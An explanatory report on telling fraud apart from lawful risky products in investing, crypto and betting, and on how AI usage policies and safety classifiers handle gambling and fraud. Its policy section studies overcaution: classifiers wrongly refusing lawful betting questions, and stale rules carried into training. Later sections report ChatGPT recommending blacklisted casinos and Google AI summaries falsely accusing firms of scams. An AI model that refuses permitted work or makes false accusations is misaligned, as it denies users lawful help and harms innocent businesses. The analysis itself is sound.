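In a civil lawsuit for deceit, a customer generally has to prove that the seller made a material false statement (one that mattered to the customer's decision), that the seller knew it was false or didn't care whether it was true, and that the customer relied on it and lost money as a result.

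Prosecutors have less to prove. The federal wire fraud statute covers schemes that use the phone or the internet to get money or property by deception. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Neder v. United States* (1999) that the deception must be material. But under a jury instruction published by the U.S. Courts, a false statement is material if it could have influenced the victim, even if the victim never relied on it.

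Prosecutors don't have to prove a financial loss. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Kousisis v. United States* (2025) concerned a painting company that won public contracts in Philadelphia by promising to buy supplies from a disadvantaged business, which only passed invoices along for a fee. The state was satisfied with the paintwork, and the company made a gross profit of over $20 million. The Court upheld the fraud convictions because the company had obtained the state's money through a lie, which the company did not dispute was material. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Kousisis v. United States and the Reach of Federal Fraud Statutes* (2025), the Court treated paying because of a lie as an injury in itself, even if the buyer gets full value.

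A model can turn these elements into four questions about any scheme:

1. What is the customer led to believe that matters to the decision to pay?
2. Is it false?
3. Who knows that it is false?
4. How does the money leave the customer, and who ends up with it?

Losing money isn't enough to show fraud. Someone who bets $100 on a football team knows that the team may lose and accepts that risk. But if the sportsbook never intended to pay winners, it hid a different risk from the bettor. Many people who promote a fraudulent scheme believe in it, so a man who recommends a Ponzi scheme to his brother may be a victim himself.

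None of the questions is about whether the product is a share, a token or a bet, or whether a token sale meets the Howey test.

### Five deceptive mechanisms

A deceptive mechanism is the way a scheme turns a specific false belief into a loss for the person who holds it. Five such mechanisms recur across finance and gambling.

In a **Ponzi scheme**, the operator pays earlier investors with later investors' money and calls the payments profit. Suppose 100 people each put $1,000 into a fund that claims to earn 10 percent a month, and the operator invests nothing. If everyone takes their monthly $100 in cash, the $100,000 lasts ten months, or less if the operator steals some of it. If everyone leaves the "profit" in the fund, their statements add up to about $314,000 after a year, while the fund still holds at most $100,000. The fund can survive only as long as its remaining cash and new deposits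 cover withdrawals. Punctual payments attract new deposits, so satisfied early customers are poor evidence that a fund is honest.

In **price pumping**, someone who holds a large amount of a cheap asset creates demand for it through false news, fake trades or promoters who hide their own stake, then sells to the people who respond. New tokens are especially easy to pump because very little money may stand behind the quoted price. Many trade against a pool of tokens and dollar stablecoins, where software keeps the number of tokens times the number of dollars constant. If the pool holds 1 million tokens and $100,000, a token costs 10 cents. A creator who sells another 9 million tokens into the pool takes out $90,000 and leaves $10,000 against 10 million tokens. The price falls 99 percent, to a tenth of a cent. In token abandonment, often called a "rug pull", the creator sells out this way or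 empties the pool, and drops the promised project.

**Long-con investment scams** rely on relationships built online. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) describes the usual sequence. A criminal makes contact by text message, social media, advertisement or dating app and soon moves the conversation to a messaging service. The victim often joins a group of supposed insiders who give advice on trading crypto or gold, then sends crypto to a fake platform. The platform shows invented profits, and the scammers offer loans so that the victim can invest more. When the victim tries to withdraw, the scammers demand "taxes" and "fees" before disappearing. Others may then offer to recover the money for another payment. Organized crime groups in Southeast Asia run many of these scams, using trafficking victims as forced labour.

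**Fake exchanges and sportsbooks** can catch people without any such relationship. The operator chooses what balance appears on the screen. *Better Business Bureau study exposes shady gambling sites* (Knowles, 2025) reports that the bureau received more than 10,000 complaints about online gambling between 2022 and mid-2025. Customers of fake sites appear to win but can't cash out. A delay alone is weak evidence of fraud, because licensed operators also check identities before paying. A demand for a fresh deposit to release the money is much stronger evidence, because an honest operator could normally deduct what it was owed from the balance.

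Sellers of **"guaranteed" picks** claim to know what will win. According to AARP, an organization for older Americans, prosecutors accused a man named Zeidman and his partners of taking more than $25 million from bettors between 2004 and 2020. Zeidman and his partners allegedly made up information about injured players, corrupt referees and fixed games, or found it online, and charged high fees for it as inside information. Zeidman pleaded guilty to conspiracy in December 2024.

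A pick seller can create a genuine winning record without any ability to predict games. Suppose he emails 1,024 people about a game, telling half that one team will win and half that the other will. He then emails only those who received the correct pick, and splits them the same way for the next game. After five games, 32 people have seen him get all five right, and he offers to sell them the sixth pick. The results they saw were real, but he hid from them that the other 992 people had received a wrong pick.

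The table shows how each mechanism can work with different products.

| Mechanism | Shares and funds | Crypto | Betting and event contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ponzi payments | A fund manager invents share trades | A non-existent trading bot pays "daily returns" | A betting syndicate pays old members with new members' money |
| Price pumping | False news lifts a thinly traded share before insiders sell | Creators promote a token, sell out and abandon it | A false injury report lifts a contract before its author sells |
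| Online relationship | A "mentor" recommends a fake broker | A new partner recommends a fake exchange | A new friend shares a site where he "always wins" |
| Blocked withdrawals | The broker demands tax in advance | The exchange demands an unlocking fee | The sportsbook demands another deposit |
| Guaranteed picks | Split predictions about a share price | Split predictions about bitcoin | Split predictions about a game |

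The way a fraud works still depends partly on the product. Hype can prop up the price of an event contract only until the event is settled, when the contract pays a dollar or nothing whatever anyone has said about it, while a worthless token can keep trading on rumours for years.

### What the loss figures count

People reported losses of $20.877 billion to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center for 2025. Investment fraud was the largest category, with $8.6 billion in losses across 72,984 complaints, an average of about $118,500 each.

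According to the FBI's annual report, crypto investment scams cost victims $7.2 billion. The report's larger figure of $11.4 billion covers every complaint that mentions cryptocurrency, including those unrelated to investing, such as one about a fake technician who asked for payment in bitcoin.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, told Congress in *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026) that reported fraud losses in 2025 were $15.9 billion, from 3 million reports. About half, $7.9 billion, came from investment scams. Adding these figures to the FBI's would count some losses twice, because the FTC's database includes complaints made to the FBI. According to AARP, the FBI collects reports of internet crime, while the FTC covers consumer scams more broadly. The FBI's total also includes $3 billion from business email compromise, in which criminals typically trick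 companies into sending payments to the wrong account.

Both agencies count what people report, and most victims don't report. The FTC cites research in which only 4.8 percent of victims of mass-market fraud complained to the government or a Better Business Bureau. Adjusting for unreported fraud, it estimates that consumers may have lost as much as $195.9 billion in 2024. That is the top of its range, and it depends heavily on how much fraud the FTC assumes goes unreported.

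The figures are of little use for measuring betting scams, because the FBI gives each complaint a single crime type and none of the types is gambling. A fake sportsbook could appear under investment, non-delivery or something else. The FBI's *Great Odds, High Risk* (2025) cites a casino industry estimate that Americans wager $673.6 billion a year in illegal and unregulated markets. That total includes money that bettors win back, so an answer shouldn't present it as money stolen.

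### Matched pairs

The four questions work best on products that look alike. Suppose two people each put $10,000 into bitcoin, one through an exchange-traded fund and the other through a platform recommended by an online acquaintance. A month later bitcoin has fallen by 40 percent. The fund investor's account shows $6,000, and she can sell her shares for roughly that amount. The platform customer's account shows $16,000, which makes the platform look like the better investment, but he can't withdraw any of it. The fund investor owns a share in some bitcoin, as the fund told her she would. The platform told its customer that he owned bitcoin too, but his money went straight to the operator.

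Some fraudsters clone a licensed sportsbook by copying its logo, layout and licence number onto a site with a similar web address. If a user asks, "Is FanDuel legit?", a model can correctly say that FanDuel is a licensed bookmaker in many states, and the user may then deposit money on the clone. The model should therefore ask where the user found the site or app. The FBI advises bettors to check their state gaming agency's website. A user who follows a link from there, instead of from a message, will usually reach the real company.

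FTX was a real crypto exchange with many customers, celebrity endorsements and, for years, working withdrawals. It promised customers that the crypto in their accounts remained theirs, but its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, let his trading firm, Alameda Research, take and spend customers' money. When customers rushed to withdraw in November 2022, about $8 billion was missing. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later, and in March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. The judge rejected his lawyers' argument that customers would get their money back through the bankruptcy. The Supreme Court later confirmed in *Kousisis* that federal fraud doesn't require a financial loss.

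FTX lied about who held its customers' money, and Bernard Madoff told much the same lie about ordinary shares. He said he was buying stock in large American companies and protecting it with options, but for years he bought nothing and kept the deposits in a bank account. When he confessed in December 2008, his clients' statements showed about $65 billion, most of which did not exist. Anyone who judged by asset class or registration would have trusted him, because he claimed to hold ordinary shares and ran a registered firm. He had also chaired the Nasdaq stock exchange, and the SEC had examined his business several times without discovering the fraud.

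A more useful check in both cases was whether anyone independent could confirm that the assets existed. Madoff kept custody of his clients' investments himself, and his auditor was a tiny suburban practice. His returns were also suspiciously smooth, with very few losing months. A model could have raised a concern about him based on these facts without knowing that he was lying.

A platform can be unregistered without being fraudulent. The CFTC's case against Polymarket, settled in 2022, was about registration. An unregistered platform that describes its contracts accurately, keeps customers' money separate from its own and pays winners isn't defrauding anyone, though its customers lack a regulator's protection.

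According to the FBI, many offshore gambling sites hide that they are overseas. If a site pays every winner but displays a fake American licence, customers get the bets they paid for but are still deceived about something many would consider important. A prosecutor could cite *Kousisis* to argue that this is fraud, just as it was fraud to lie about the paint supplier.

### Memecoins, losing customers and insiders

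When Donald Trump's memecoin launched in January 2025, its website disclosed that companies linked to him held 80 percent of the planned supply and would gain access to it over three years. Buyers who read this knew that insiders could profit by selling to them. Many buyers later lost money, but nobody was deceived on that point. A token whose creator advertises a "fair launch" while secretly holding 80 percent through dozens of wallets would be a fraud, even if its price chart were the same. To tell the two apart, a model needs to compare what the creators said with who held the tokens, because the price can collapse in either case.

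Disclosing one fact doesn't make the rest of a sale honest, because a token's creators might still fake trading volume or invent a partnership. Disclosure also doesn't make the token a good purchase, and a model can tell the user plainly that holders of 80 percent of a token can make its price collapse whenever they sell.

Betting apps can exploit customers without lying to them about the bets. A sportsbook knows who loses, how quickly, and which offers bring them back. It can send bonuses to heavy losers while limiting how much winners can bet. In April 2025 Baltimore sued DraftKings and FanDuel, alleging that they used customers' data to target problem gamblers. Even if the allegation is true, the odds on the screen may be accurate and the withdrawals prompt, so asking the second question reveals no obvious false statement. The conduct would be better described as exploitation, which may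 break consumer protection law without being fraud.

It would look more like fraud if a company told losing customers that anyone could beat the odds and concealed that it cuts off people who do. The jury instruction from the U.S. Courts covers omissions and concealment as well as outright lies, and a customer may reasonably want to know that the app will not let them win for long. It is less clear whether a court would consider this omission fraudulent, especially if the terms of service mention limits.

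When someone trades event contracts on inside information, it is unclear who is deceived. Suppose a television editor knows who won a pre-recorded talent show. He buys 10,000 contracts on the winner at 30 cents each, paying $3,000, and later collects $10,000. Traders on the other side lose $7,000 and may feel cheated, even though the editor told them nothing.

American law often treats the owner of the information as the victim. The editor's employer trusted him to keep the result secret, and he pretended to be loyal while using it for himself. The Supreme Court took this approach in *Carpenter v. United States* (1987), which involved a *Wall Street Journal* reporter who leaked his forthcoming columns to traders. A CFTC rule likewise bans trading on information obtained through deception or a breach of trust. It doesn't ban every informational advantage, since derivatives markets have long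 allowed a grain company to trade on what it knows about its own business. Some economists welcome trades by insiders because they make prices more accurate.

The editor's trade doesn't make the exchange a scam. It would be one only if the exchange created a false belief, for example by advertising a ban on insiders while knowingly letting them trade. Without such evidence, a model should warn that the person on the other side of a contract may already know the outcome. The warning matters most for events that a few people control or learn about early. A performer who bets on her own setlist and then changes it to win is doing something worse than trading on inside knowledge, because she also manipulates the outcome.

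### Where persuasion becomes deception

Much advertising, such as the slogan "Feel the thrill," influences people without asserting anything that could be false. "Guaranteed winner" gives bettors a factual reason to expect a profit, and it is false of any honest sporting contest. Claims that are technically accurate but leave the wrong impression are harder to classify.

A class action filed in Massachusetts in December 2023 challenges a DraftKings offer of a $1,000 bonus to new customers. The plaintiffs say customers had to deposit $5,000 and bet $25,000 within 90 days to get the full amount. At odds of −110, a customer loses about 4.5 percent of each stake on average, so betting $25,000 would cost around $1,140, more than the bonus. Anyone who looked for the terms could find them, but the plaintiffs argue that the headline would still mislead an ordinary customer, which is plausible given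 the expected loss.

The phrase "risk-free bet" is harder to defend. In many such offers, a customer who loses $100 gets a $100 credit for another bet, and if that bet wins, the sportsbook pays the winnings but keeps the credit. With an even chance of winning at −110, the credit is worth about $45, so the losing customer is still about $55 worse off on average. Some state regulators have banned the phrase for this reason.

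A clear lie isn't always fraud. In *Kousisis*, Justice Neil Gorsuch imagined a babysitter who lies about her criminal record, takes excellent care of the children and collects her pay. He worried that the majority's approach would make her a federal criminal. The majority relied on materiality to exclude everyday lies but, as the Congressional Research Service notes, did not decide which test of materiality applies. Under a broad test, a lie is material if a reasonable person would consider it important, or if the liar knew that this customer would. Under a narrower one, it must go to the essence of the bargain. A false claim that a famous footballer uses a betting app might be material only under the broad test, while a false claim that the app pays winners would be material under both.

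Consumer protection law defines deception more broadly. The FTC can act against a practice that is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something important, without proving that the company meant to mislead them. A model can therefore call an advertisement misleading based on the advertisement and its terms, but it needs some evidence of what the people running the company knew before it calls the company fraudulent.

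### Objections to the method

One objection is that the method depends on facts a model can't get. In 2021 almost nobody outside FTX's inner circle could have answered the second question correctly. A model's search for a specific lie would probably have found none, whereas a blanket warning that "all crypto exchanges are scams" would have protected its users from FTX.

The blanket verdict would also have been wrong about many exchanges that did return their customers' money, and it would not have protected anyone from Madoff. A careful model could have told customers that it had no evidence of fraud at FTX, that no independent party had confirmed the exchange held their assets, and that they should not keep more there than they could afford to lose. Customers who followed that advice would have lost less, even if the model had not detected the fraud. But no set of questions will uncover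 the frauds that leave no public trace until they collapse.

The second objection is that asset class is evidence of fraud risk. *Five Fraud Stats From 2025*, from Fraud.org, reports that about 15 percent of people who invested in crypto found that the investment was a scam. If that figure is roughly right, a model should treat an unknown token platform as more likely to be fraudulent than an unknown savings account.

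Some invented numbers show how much the base rate of fraud in a category should matter. Suppose that 60 percent of scams demand a fee before releasing a withdrawal, and only 1 percent of honest platforms do. If 15 percent of the platforms in a category are scams, the demand raises the probability of a scam to 91 percent. If only 1 percent are, it raises the probability to 38 percent. Suppose the customer also first heard of the platform from a stranger online, which is true of 50 percent of scams and 1 percent of honest platforms. If the two signs are independent, the probability is above 96 percent in both categories. The base rate matters most when the model knows little else, and specific facts about the scheme soon outweigh it. What a model should say at 38 percent depends on how harmful it would be to miss a scam compared with wrongly warning against an honest platform.

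The model also has to use a base rate for the right category of product. The 15 percent figure covers people and everything they bought as "crypto", presumably including tokens pushed by online acquaintances. It is very weak evidence about a bitcoin fund listed on an American stock exchange, which is a different product.

The last objection is that some of the worst harm involves no deception, so a method that checks only for deception would miss this harm. Someone can lose their savings on a licensed app with accurate odds, and the method would be right to find no fraud. But the FTC's mandate covers unfair practices separately from deceptive ones, and a model can also consider them separately. If a user says that he has lost $8,000 since August and that the app keeps sending him bonuses, the model can tell him that the company earns more when he loses more, that the bonuses give him a reason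 to keep betting, and that he can ask to be barred from the app. The model can say all this without calling the company a scam, and the user needs to hear it even if every advertisement he saw was true.

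## What do AI companies' usage policies say about gambling, crypto and fraud?

An AI company's published usage policy sets out what customers may and may not do with its models. Some rules ban types of product, such as gambling, and others ban behaviour, such as running a scam. Companies also use these policies to train models to refuse requests, so an outdated rule can lead to outdated answers.

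*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) compared the policies of 30 developers and counted 127 distinct restrictions. All 30 developers prohibited content that breaks the law, but they agreed on much less beyond that. For example, Anthropic had 69 restrictions and Perplexity had 12.

### The current rules

OpenAI and Anthropic both revised their policies in November 2026. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) dates from 17 December 2024. The Meta policy in the table is older and came with Llama 2, an open model released in July 2023.

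| Policy | Gambling | Crypto | Multi-level marketing | Payday lending | Fraud | Local law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2026 | Bans "real money gambling" | Not named | Not named | Not named | Bans deceit, scams and impersonation | Bans "illicit activities" |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Not named | Named only in rules on financial advice | Not named, but bans pyramid schemes | Not named, but bans predatory lending | Bans a detailed list of dishonest acts | Bans breaking the law "in your jurisdiction" |
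| Google, 2024 | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named | Bans "frauds, scams, or other deceptive actions" | Bans breaking "applicable law" |
| Meta (Llama 2), 2023 | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named | Bans fraud and deliberate deception | Bans unlawful activity |

None of the four policies defines fraud, but all treat it as conduct rather than a type of product. Anthropic's policy is the most detailed. It bans fake licences and websites that mimic legitimate ones, which would include a cloned sportsbook. It also bans publishing pages that hide their origin so that AI systems will find them. For example, an unlicensed casino might run a network of review sites that pose as independent.

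Under Anthropic's rule on crypto advice, a business that uses Claude to recommend that a customer buy particular "digital assets" must have a qualified person review the recommendation first and must disclose that it used AI. The same requirements apply to recommendations of shares and annuities, but not to general explanations of how investing works.

Google's policy lists instructions for accessing "illegal or regulated substances, goods, or services" as an example of facilitating illegal activity. A licensed sportsbook is a regulated service, so someone could read this as a ban on explaining how to open an account. But the example appears under a rule about breaking the law, which suggests that Google meant unlawful access. Google also allows exceptions for educational purposes.

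### OpenAI's gambling rule since 2023

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2023), from that February, banned activity with a "high risk of economic harm". *Do Anything Now*, a study of prompts that people use to get around models' safeguards, reproduces the details OpenAI gave that year. *Do Anything Now* (2023) lists four activities under economic harm:

- multi-level marketing, in which sellers earn commission on the sales of people they recruit
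- gambling
- payday lending, meaning small, expensive loans that borrowers repay within weeks
- automated decisions about who qualifies for credit, jobs, education or public assistance

In January 2024 OpenAI split its policy into three lists (Bai, 2024, *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs*). One applied to everyone and the other two to people building on OpenAI's models. The rules for builders now banned "facilitating real money gambling or payday lending", wording that appears in *ARES* (2026), a paper on safety training. OpenAI had dropped multi-level marketing from this ban and limited "gambling" to games played for real money, which excludes poker played with worthless chips.

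OpenAI merged the lists again on 29 October 2025 and gave "real money gambling" its own line, without payday lending. The 2026 policy keeps this line in its "Protect people" section, which also covers terrorism and weapons. The 2023 rule on automated eligibility decisions has become a wider ban on automating high-stakes actions without human review, including in finance and credit. Neither the 2023 list nor the current one names crypto.

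OpenAI has not explained these changes. It says in its changelog that the 2024 revision made the policies clearer and that the 2025 one created a universal set of policies. *We're updating our Usage Policies*, OpenAI's summary of the November 2026 changes, mentions neither gambling nor fraud. A lender that deceives borrowers or exploits their vulnerabilities still breaks OpenAI's rules, so the changes don't show that the company now approves of payday lending.

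### Anthropic's move away from naming products

Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) prohibited customers from using its products to "gamble or bet on sports". Licensed online sportsbooks had by then operated in New Jersey for five years. The rule appeared under "Illegal or highly regulated goods or services", which was accurate because licensed betting is highly regulated. But the same list included human trafficking, so a training example based on that list could easily imply that all sports betting is a crime.

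Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), which took effect on 6 June 2024, no longer included the gambling rule and gave no reason for the change. It moved multi-level marketing into a section on fraudulent and predatory practices and added payday loans and title loans (loans secured by the borrower's car).

By November 2026 Anthropic had replaced these product names with "pyramid schemes, predatory lending, or abusive debt collection". The new terms describe conduct more closely. A multi-level marketing company can operate legally in the United States if it pays its sellers mainly for sales to real customers, but a pyramid scheme pays them mainly for recruiting. Anthropic now also says its rules "do not categorically prohibit use by any particular industry".

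### From a line in a policy to a refusal

Usage policies govern what customers do. As Klyman points out, developers need separate rules for how the model should behave. The 2023 ban on betting with Claude's help did not prohibit questions about betting law, but training can erase the distinction between the two.

Developers first turn policies into hazard categories. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) derived 314 risk categories from government regulations and 16 company documents. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) used these categories to build a safety test. People or models write and label example requests for each category, and developers train safety classifiers on these examples.

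The labels depend on where someone draws the boundary between acceptable requests and violations. *AEGIS* (2024), which describes a dataset for training classifiers, has a category called "Economic Harm". It explains that every category needs a written guideline covering "hard negatives", acceptable requests that resemble violations. The next table shows how a labeller might treat four invented requests.

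| Request | Under a ban on real-money gambling | Under a ban on deception |
|---|---|---|
| Explain what odds of +150 mean | Allowed, if the guideline separates explaining from betting | Allowed |
| Place a $20 bet through the user's licensed sportsbook account | Violation | Allowed |
| Write bonus offers for the customers who lost most last month | Violation | Unclear, since the offers may be exploitative without being false |
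| Write a false injury report to raise the price of an event contract | Violation | Violation |

If labellers mark the first request as a violation, the classifier will learn to treat odds as a warning sign. Even correct labels can lead to many wrong refusals. Suppose users ask 10,000 questions about betting, and 200 of them break a gambling rule. A classifier that catches 95 percent of the violations and wrongly blocks 5 percent of the other questions will block 190 violations and 490 acceptable questions, so 72 percent of its blocks will be mistakes.

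Companies also use their policies to train the main model. Klyman quotes OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, which says the company removed some policy-violating content from the pretraining data and trained the model to refuse certain requests. Meta similarly used human feedback to discourage Llama 2 from giving unqualified financial advice.

A usage policy can determine which refusals count as mistakes. When Anthropic tested Claude 3 for unhelpful refusals, it looked for harmless requests that the model had wrongly treated as policy violations. Refusing to help place a sports bet was correct under Anthropic's 2023 policy, but could be an error under its 2026 policy if the user lived in a state where the bet was lawful.

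Old policies can remain in training material. *SAFER* (2025), a paper on training models to reason about safety, includes rules identical to the fraud section of Anthropic's 2024 policy, including its references to payday loans and multi-level marketing. *ARES*, from April 2026, still includes OpenAI's rule on "real money gambling or payday lending", about six months after OpenAI changed it. These are research papers, so they don't show what any commercial model learned. But a developer who reuses such rules could teach a new model restrictions that the original company has dropped.

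A classifier's categories may also differ from the policy's. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) reproduces the categories for Llama Guard 3 Vision, a Meta classifier for text and images. They include financial crimes and financial advice, but there is no separate category for gambling. Some newer classifiers, such as *SingGuard* (2026), let operators change the rules at runtime.

A model's refusal or answer is therefore poor evidence of whether the policy allows a request. Anthropic warns that a block does not by itself indicate a violation. OpenAI banned gambling uses of its models, yet ChatGPT recommended ten blacklisted casinos to reporters posing as Greek users.

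Companies can also act against a customer's account. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) reports that OpenAI banned accounts linked to romance scammers and to people posing as law firms. OpenAI based these bans on what the account holders were doing, and lawyers and dating agencies could still use ChatGPT.

### What each kind of rule does well

A rule against a product depends on facts that can change. Regulators may start licensing the product, companies may redesign it, or a new product may appear that only partly fits the category. A rule against lying to customers about whether they can withdraw their money doesn't depend on those facts, so it applies as well to a fake crypto exchange in 2026 as it would have to a fake stockbroker in 1990.

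A company may have reasons to ban a product even after it becomes legal. If OpenAI bans gambling because it considers gambling harmful, the opening of Missouri's sportsbooks gives it no reason to change the rule. OpenAI has not said why it bans gambling, so outsiders can't tell whether its reason still applies.

Naming a product also makes a rule clearer. A developer planning a sports betting app knows from OpenAI's policy that the app is a problem, while a ban on "predatory" conduct leaves more room for argument. Rules that name a product are also easier to enforce. A reviewer can see that a customer is running a casino without proving that anyone lied. Deception is harder to detect, because a fraudster who asks a model to write an advertisement is unlikely to mention it.

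A product ban can also be a sensible precaution when the company can't check licences. A chatbot usually has no proof of a user's location or age, and it may have no reliable way to tell a licensed sportsbook's website from a fake copy. Refusing to place any bets avoids these problems, but it also turns away people who could bet lawfully.

A third approach is to refer to the law. Klyman notes that general bans on unlawful content make policies more adaptable because the laws they refer to can change. Anthropic didn't need to rewrite its policy when Missouri's sportsbooks opened or India banned online money games. But applying such a policy requires knowing the current law, so a model with outdated knowledge will apply it incorrectly where the law has changed.

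Cloud services such as Amazon's distribute models from many developers, each with its own policy. According to Klyman, to satisfy every developer with a single policy, a service would have to apply the strictest rule in each category to every model. One developer's gambling ban would then also restrict customers who use another developer's model.

### Advertising and shopping rules

Advertising platforms had to revise product bans years before AI companies did. In January 2018 Facebook, now Meta, banned ads for cryptocurrency, initial coin offerings (sales of new tokens) and binary options (all-or-nothing bets on a price). It said that sellers often used misleading promotions, and that it had made the ban broad on purpose while it improved its detection of deception. Google announced a similar crypto ban that March and started enforcing it in June.

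Both companies began making exceptions within the year. Facebook let approved crypto advertisers return in June 2018 but still excluded initial coin offerings. In October Google allowed advertisements from regulated exchanges in the United States and Japan. In August 2021 Google let more exchanges, as well as crypto wallets, advertise in the United States if they had the required registrations. That December Meta increased the number of licences it accepted as proof of eligibility from 3 to 27.

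Google's next exception allowed advertisements for trusts that hold crypto, including spot bitcoin funds. Google announced it in December 2023, and it took effect in the United States on 29 January 2024, less than three weeks after the SEC approved the funds. In January 2026 Google also began accepting American advertisements for prediction markets from federally regulated companies. Federal regulation is a convenient test, but it doesn't settle whether a state can forbid the product, a problem that has affected Kalshi's customers in Utah.

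The 2018 bans made some sense, because the platforms could not yet reliably separate honest crypto companies from fraudulent ones. Once the platforms had a workable way to tell the two apart, they replaced the bans with licence checks. A model whose training data covered the original bans but not the later changes could give an exchange in 2022 the wrong answer that Google doesn't accept crypto advertising.

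OpenAI's *Commerce policies* (2026), updated on 29 September, set similar rules for shopping in ChatGPT. They exclude sportsbooks, online casinos and crypto sales. OpenAI says it excludes crypto because payment networks and financial partners commonly restrict it. The same list excludes cruise tickets because customers too often dispute the charges. Exclusion from ChatGPT's shopping pages is therefore not evidence that a product is fraudulent.

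### How the policies would treat a football contract

Suppose Kalshi offers a contract at 40 cents that pays one dollar if a certain football team wins on Sunday. None of the current policies clearly prohibits a model from explaining the contract or the dispute over its legality. All of them prohibit using a model to build a fake exchange that takes people's money for such contracts. They differ on helping a customer trade.

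How OpenAI's policy treats a prediction-market contract depends on whether the contract is "real money gambling", which the policy doesn't define. Court rulings on whether the contract is a swap don't settle this, because it could be both a swap and gambling. A poll by the campaign against these contracts suggests that most Americans would call them gambling. If OpenAI instead treated the contract as a financial product, its ban on automating high-stakes financial actions without human review might still cover a program that trades by itself. OpenAI's shopping rules are no clearer, because they exclude services for "wagering money" but don't mention prediction markets.

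Anthropic's policy doesn't ban gambling, so the law where the customer lives matters more. Anthropic doesn't say whose view counts when state and federal authorities disagree, as they do in Utah. Under its rules on financial advice, a business that uses Claude to recommend a prediction-market contract to a customer must have a qualified person review the recommendation if the contract is an "investment product". A business that recommends the equivalent bet at a sportsbook might not need a review, although the customer could win or lose the same amount.

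Google's policy and Meta's Llama 2 policy also largely defer to the law. Meta's adds a ban on practising a financial profession without a licence, which might apply to someone who uses the model to sell trading advice.

Whoever labels training examples has to resolve these ambiguities. If the guideline doesn't mention event contracts, a classifier may rely on vocabulary. It could allow a request to "buy 10 contracts at 40 cents" as trading but block a request to "bet $4 at +150" on the same team as gambling, even though the two have the same payoff before fees.

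## Which mistake costs more, calling a lawful product a scam or endorsing a scam?

Endorsing a scam usually costs the person asking far more. A user who is wrongly warned off a lawful product may miss an evening's betting or some investment returns, while the average investment fraud reported to the FBI for 2025 cost about $118,500. But false alarms also hurt firms that did nothing wrong, and a model has other options besides calling a product a scam or endorsing it.

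"Endorsing" here means telling the user that a product is honest. A model can say that a licensed sportsbook isn't a scam and still warn that most of its customers lose money.

### Who pays for each mistake

When a model wrongly calls a product a scam, the user loses a lawful option and the firm loses a customer. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar contractor, sued Google in March 2025, alleging that Google's AI-generated search summaries said the state's attorney general was suing the company over deceptive sales. The government had never sued the company, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. Former customers cancelled their contracts after finding reports of such a case through Google, according to the complaint.

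In a similar dispute, a Munich court granted an interim injunction on 28 May 2026 against Google, whose AI summaries had falsely tied two publishing companies to scams, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* reports that the false statements appeared for searches that included the word "scam". ABP Live's *German Court Holds Google Responsible For Fake AI Responses* reports that the judges rejected Google's argument that users could check the linked sources themselves, and that Google planned to appeal.

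When a model endorses a scam, the user bears nearly all of the loss. Victims rarely recover their savings, because nobody can reverse a crypto transfer and the operator is often abroad or unknown.

### The threshold for an accusation

Suppose a model can give only two answers, "it's a scam" and "it's honest", and assigns probability *p* to fraud. A false alarm does harm *F*, a missed scam does harm *M*, and a correct answer does no harm.

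- Calling the product a scam has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*.
- Endorsing it has an expected cost of *p* × *M*.

Calling the product a scam does less expected harm than endorsing it when (1 − *p*)*F* < *pM*, or equivalently when *p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*). *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) explains this standard rule for errors that do unequal harm. With invented values of *F* = 100 and *M* = 5,000, the threshold is 100/5,100, or about 2 percent.

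The threshold rises when false alarms are the worse error. *Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* (2010) describes a program for spotting malicious edits and assumes that wrongly flagging a good edit is up to 50 times as bad as missing a bad one. At a ratio of 50 to 1, the formula gives a threshold of 98 percent. In the project's own data, the best threshold reached 100 percent once a false alarm was treated as more than 30 times as bad as a miss, which made the detector useless.

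*M* also depends on how much money the user is about to risk. If someone wants to put $20 on a football contract and can lose no more than that, *M* is 20 and the threshold is 100/120, or 83 percent.

A threshold of 2 percent also requires a precise estimate of *p*. If the model estimates 3 percent when the true figure is 1 percent, it gives the wrong answer. *How Many LLMs Does It Take to Classify Suspicious Email* (Bartell, 2026) tested ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini six times with identical emails and prompts. ChatGPT processed every email, but its scores and categories were highly inconsistent. Copilot processed fewer and was accurate on those, while Gemini returned some partial or malformed results.

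### A third answer

A model can also tell the user what to check before paying, such as whether the state regulator's website lists the company. Suppose the time and delay amount to a loss of 20 for the user, and the check always reveals the truth and always changes what the user does. The loss from this answer is then *c* = 20, whatever the probability of fraud.

Checking has a lower expected cost than endorsing when 20 is less than 5,000*p*, which means *p* is above *c*/*M*, or 0.4 percent. It has a lower expected cost than calling the product a scam when 20 is less than 100(1 − *p*), which means *p* is below 1 − *c*/*F*, or 80 percent. The table shows the expected costs at four probabilities. The last two were worked out earlier for a platform that demands a fee before releasing a withdrawal, when 1 percent or 15 percent of such platforms are scams.

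| Probability of fraud | Call it a scam | Endorse it | Advise a check | Cheapest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 99.8 | 10 | 20 | Endorse it |
| 2% | 98 | 100 | 20 | Advise a check |
| 38% | 62 | 1,900 | 20 | Advise a check |
| 91% | 9 | 4,550 | 20 | Call it a scam |

At 2 percent, the first two answers cost almost the same, and checking costs about a fifth as much as either. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) makes the general point that an option to withhold a verdict lowers the total cost, provided the system uses it only when it costs the least.

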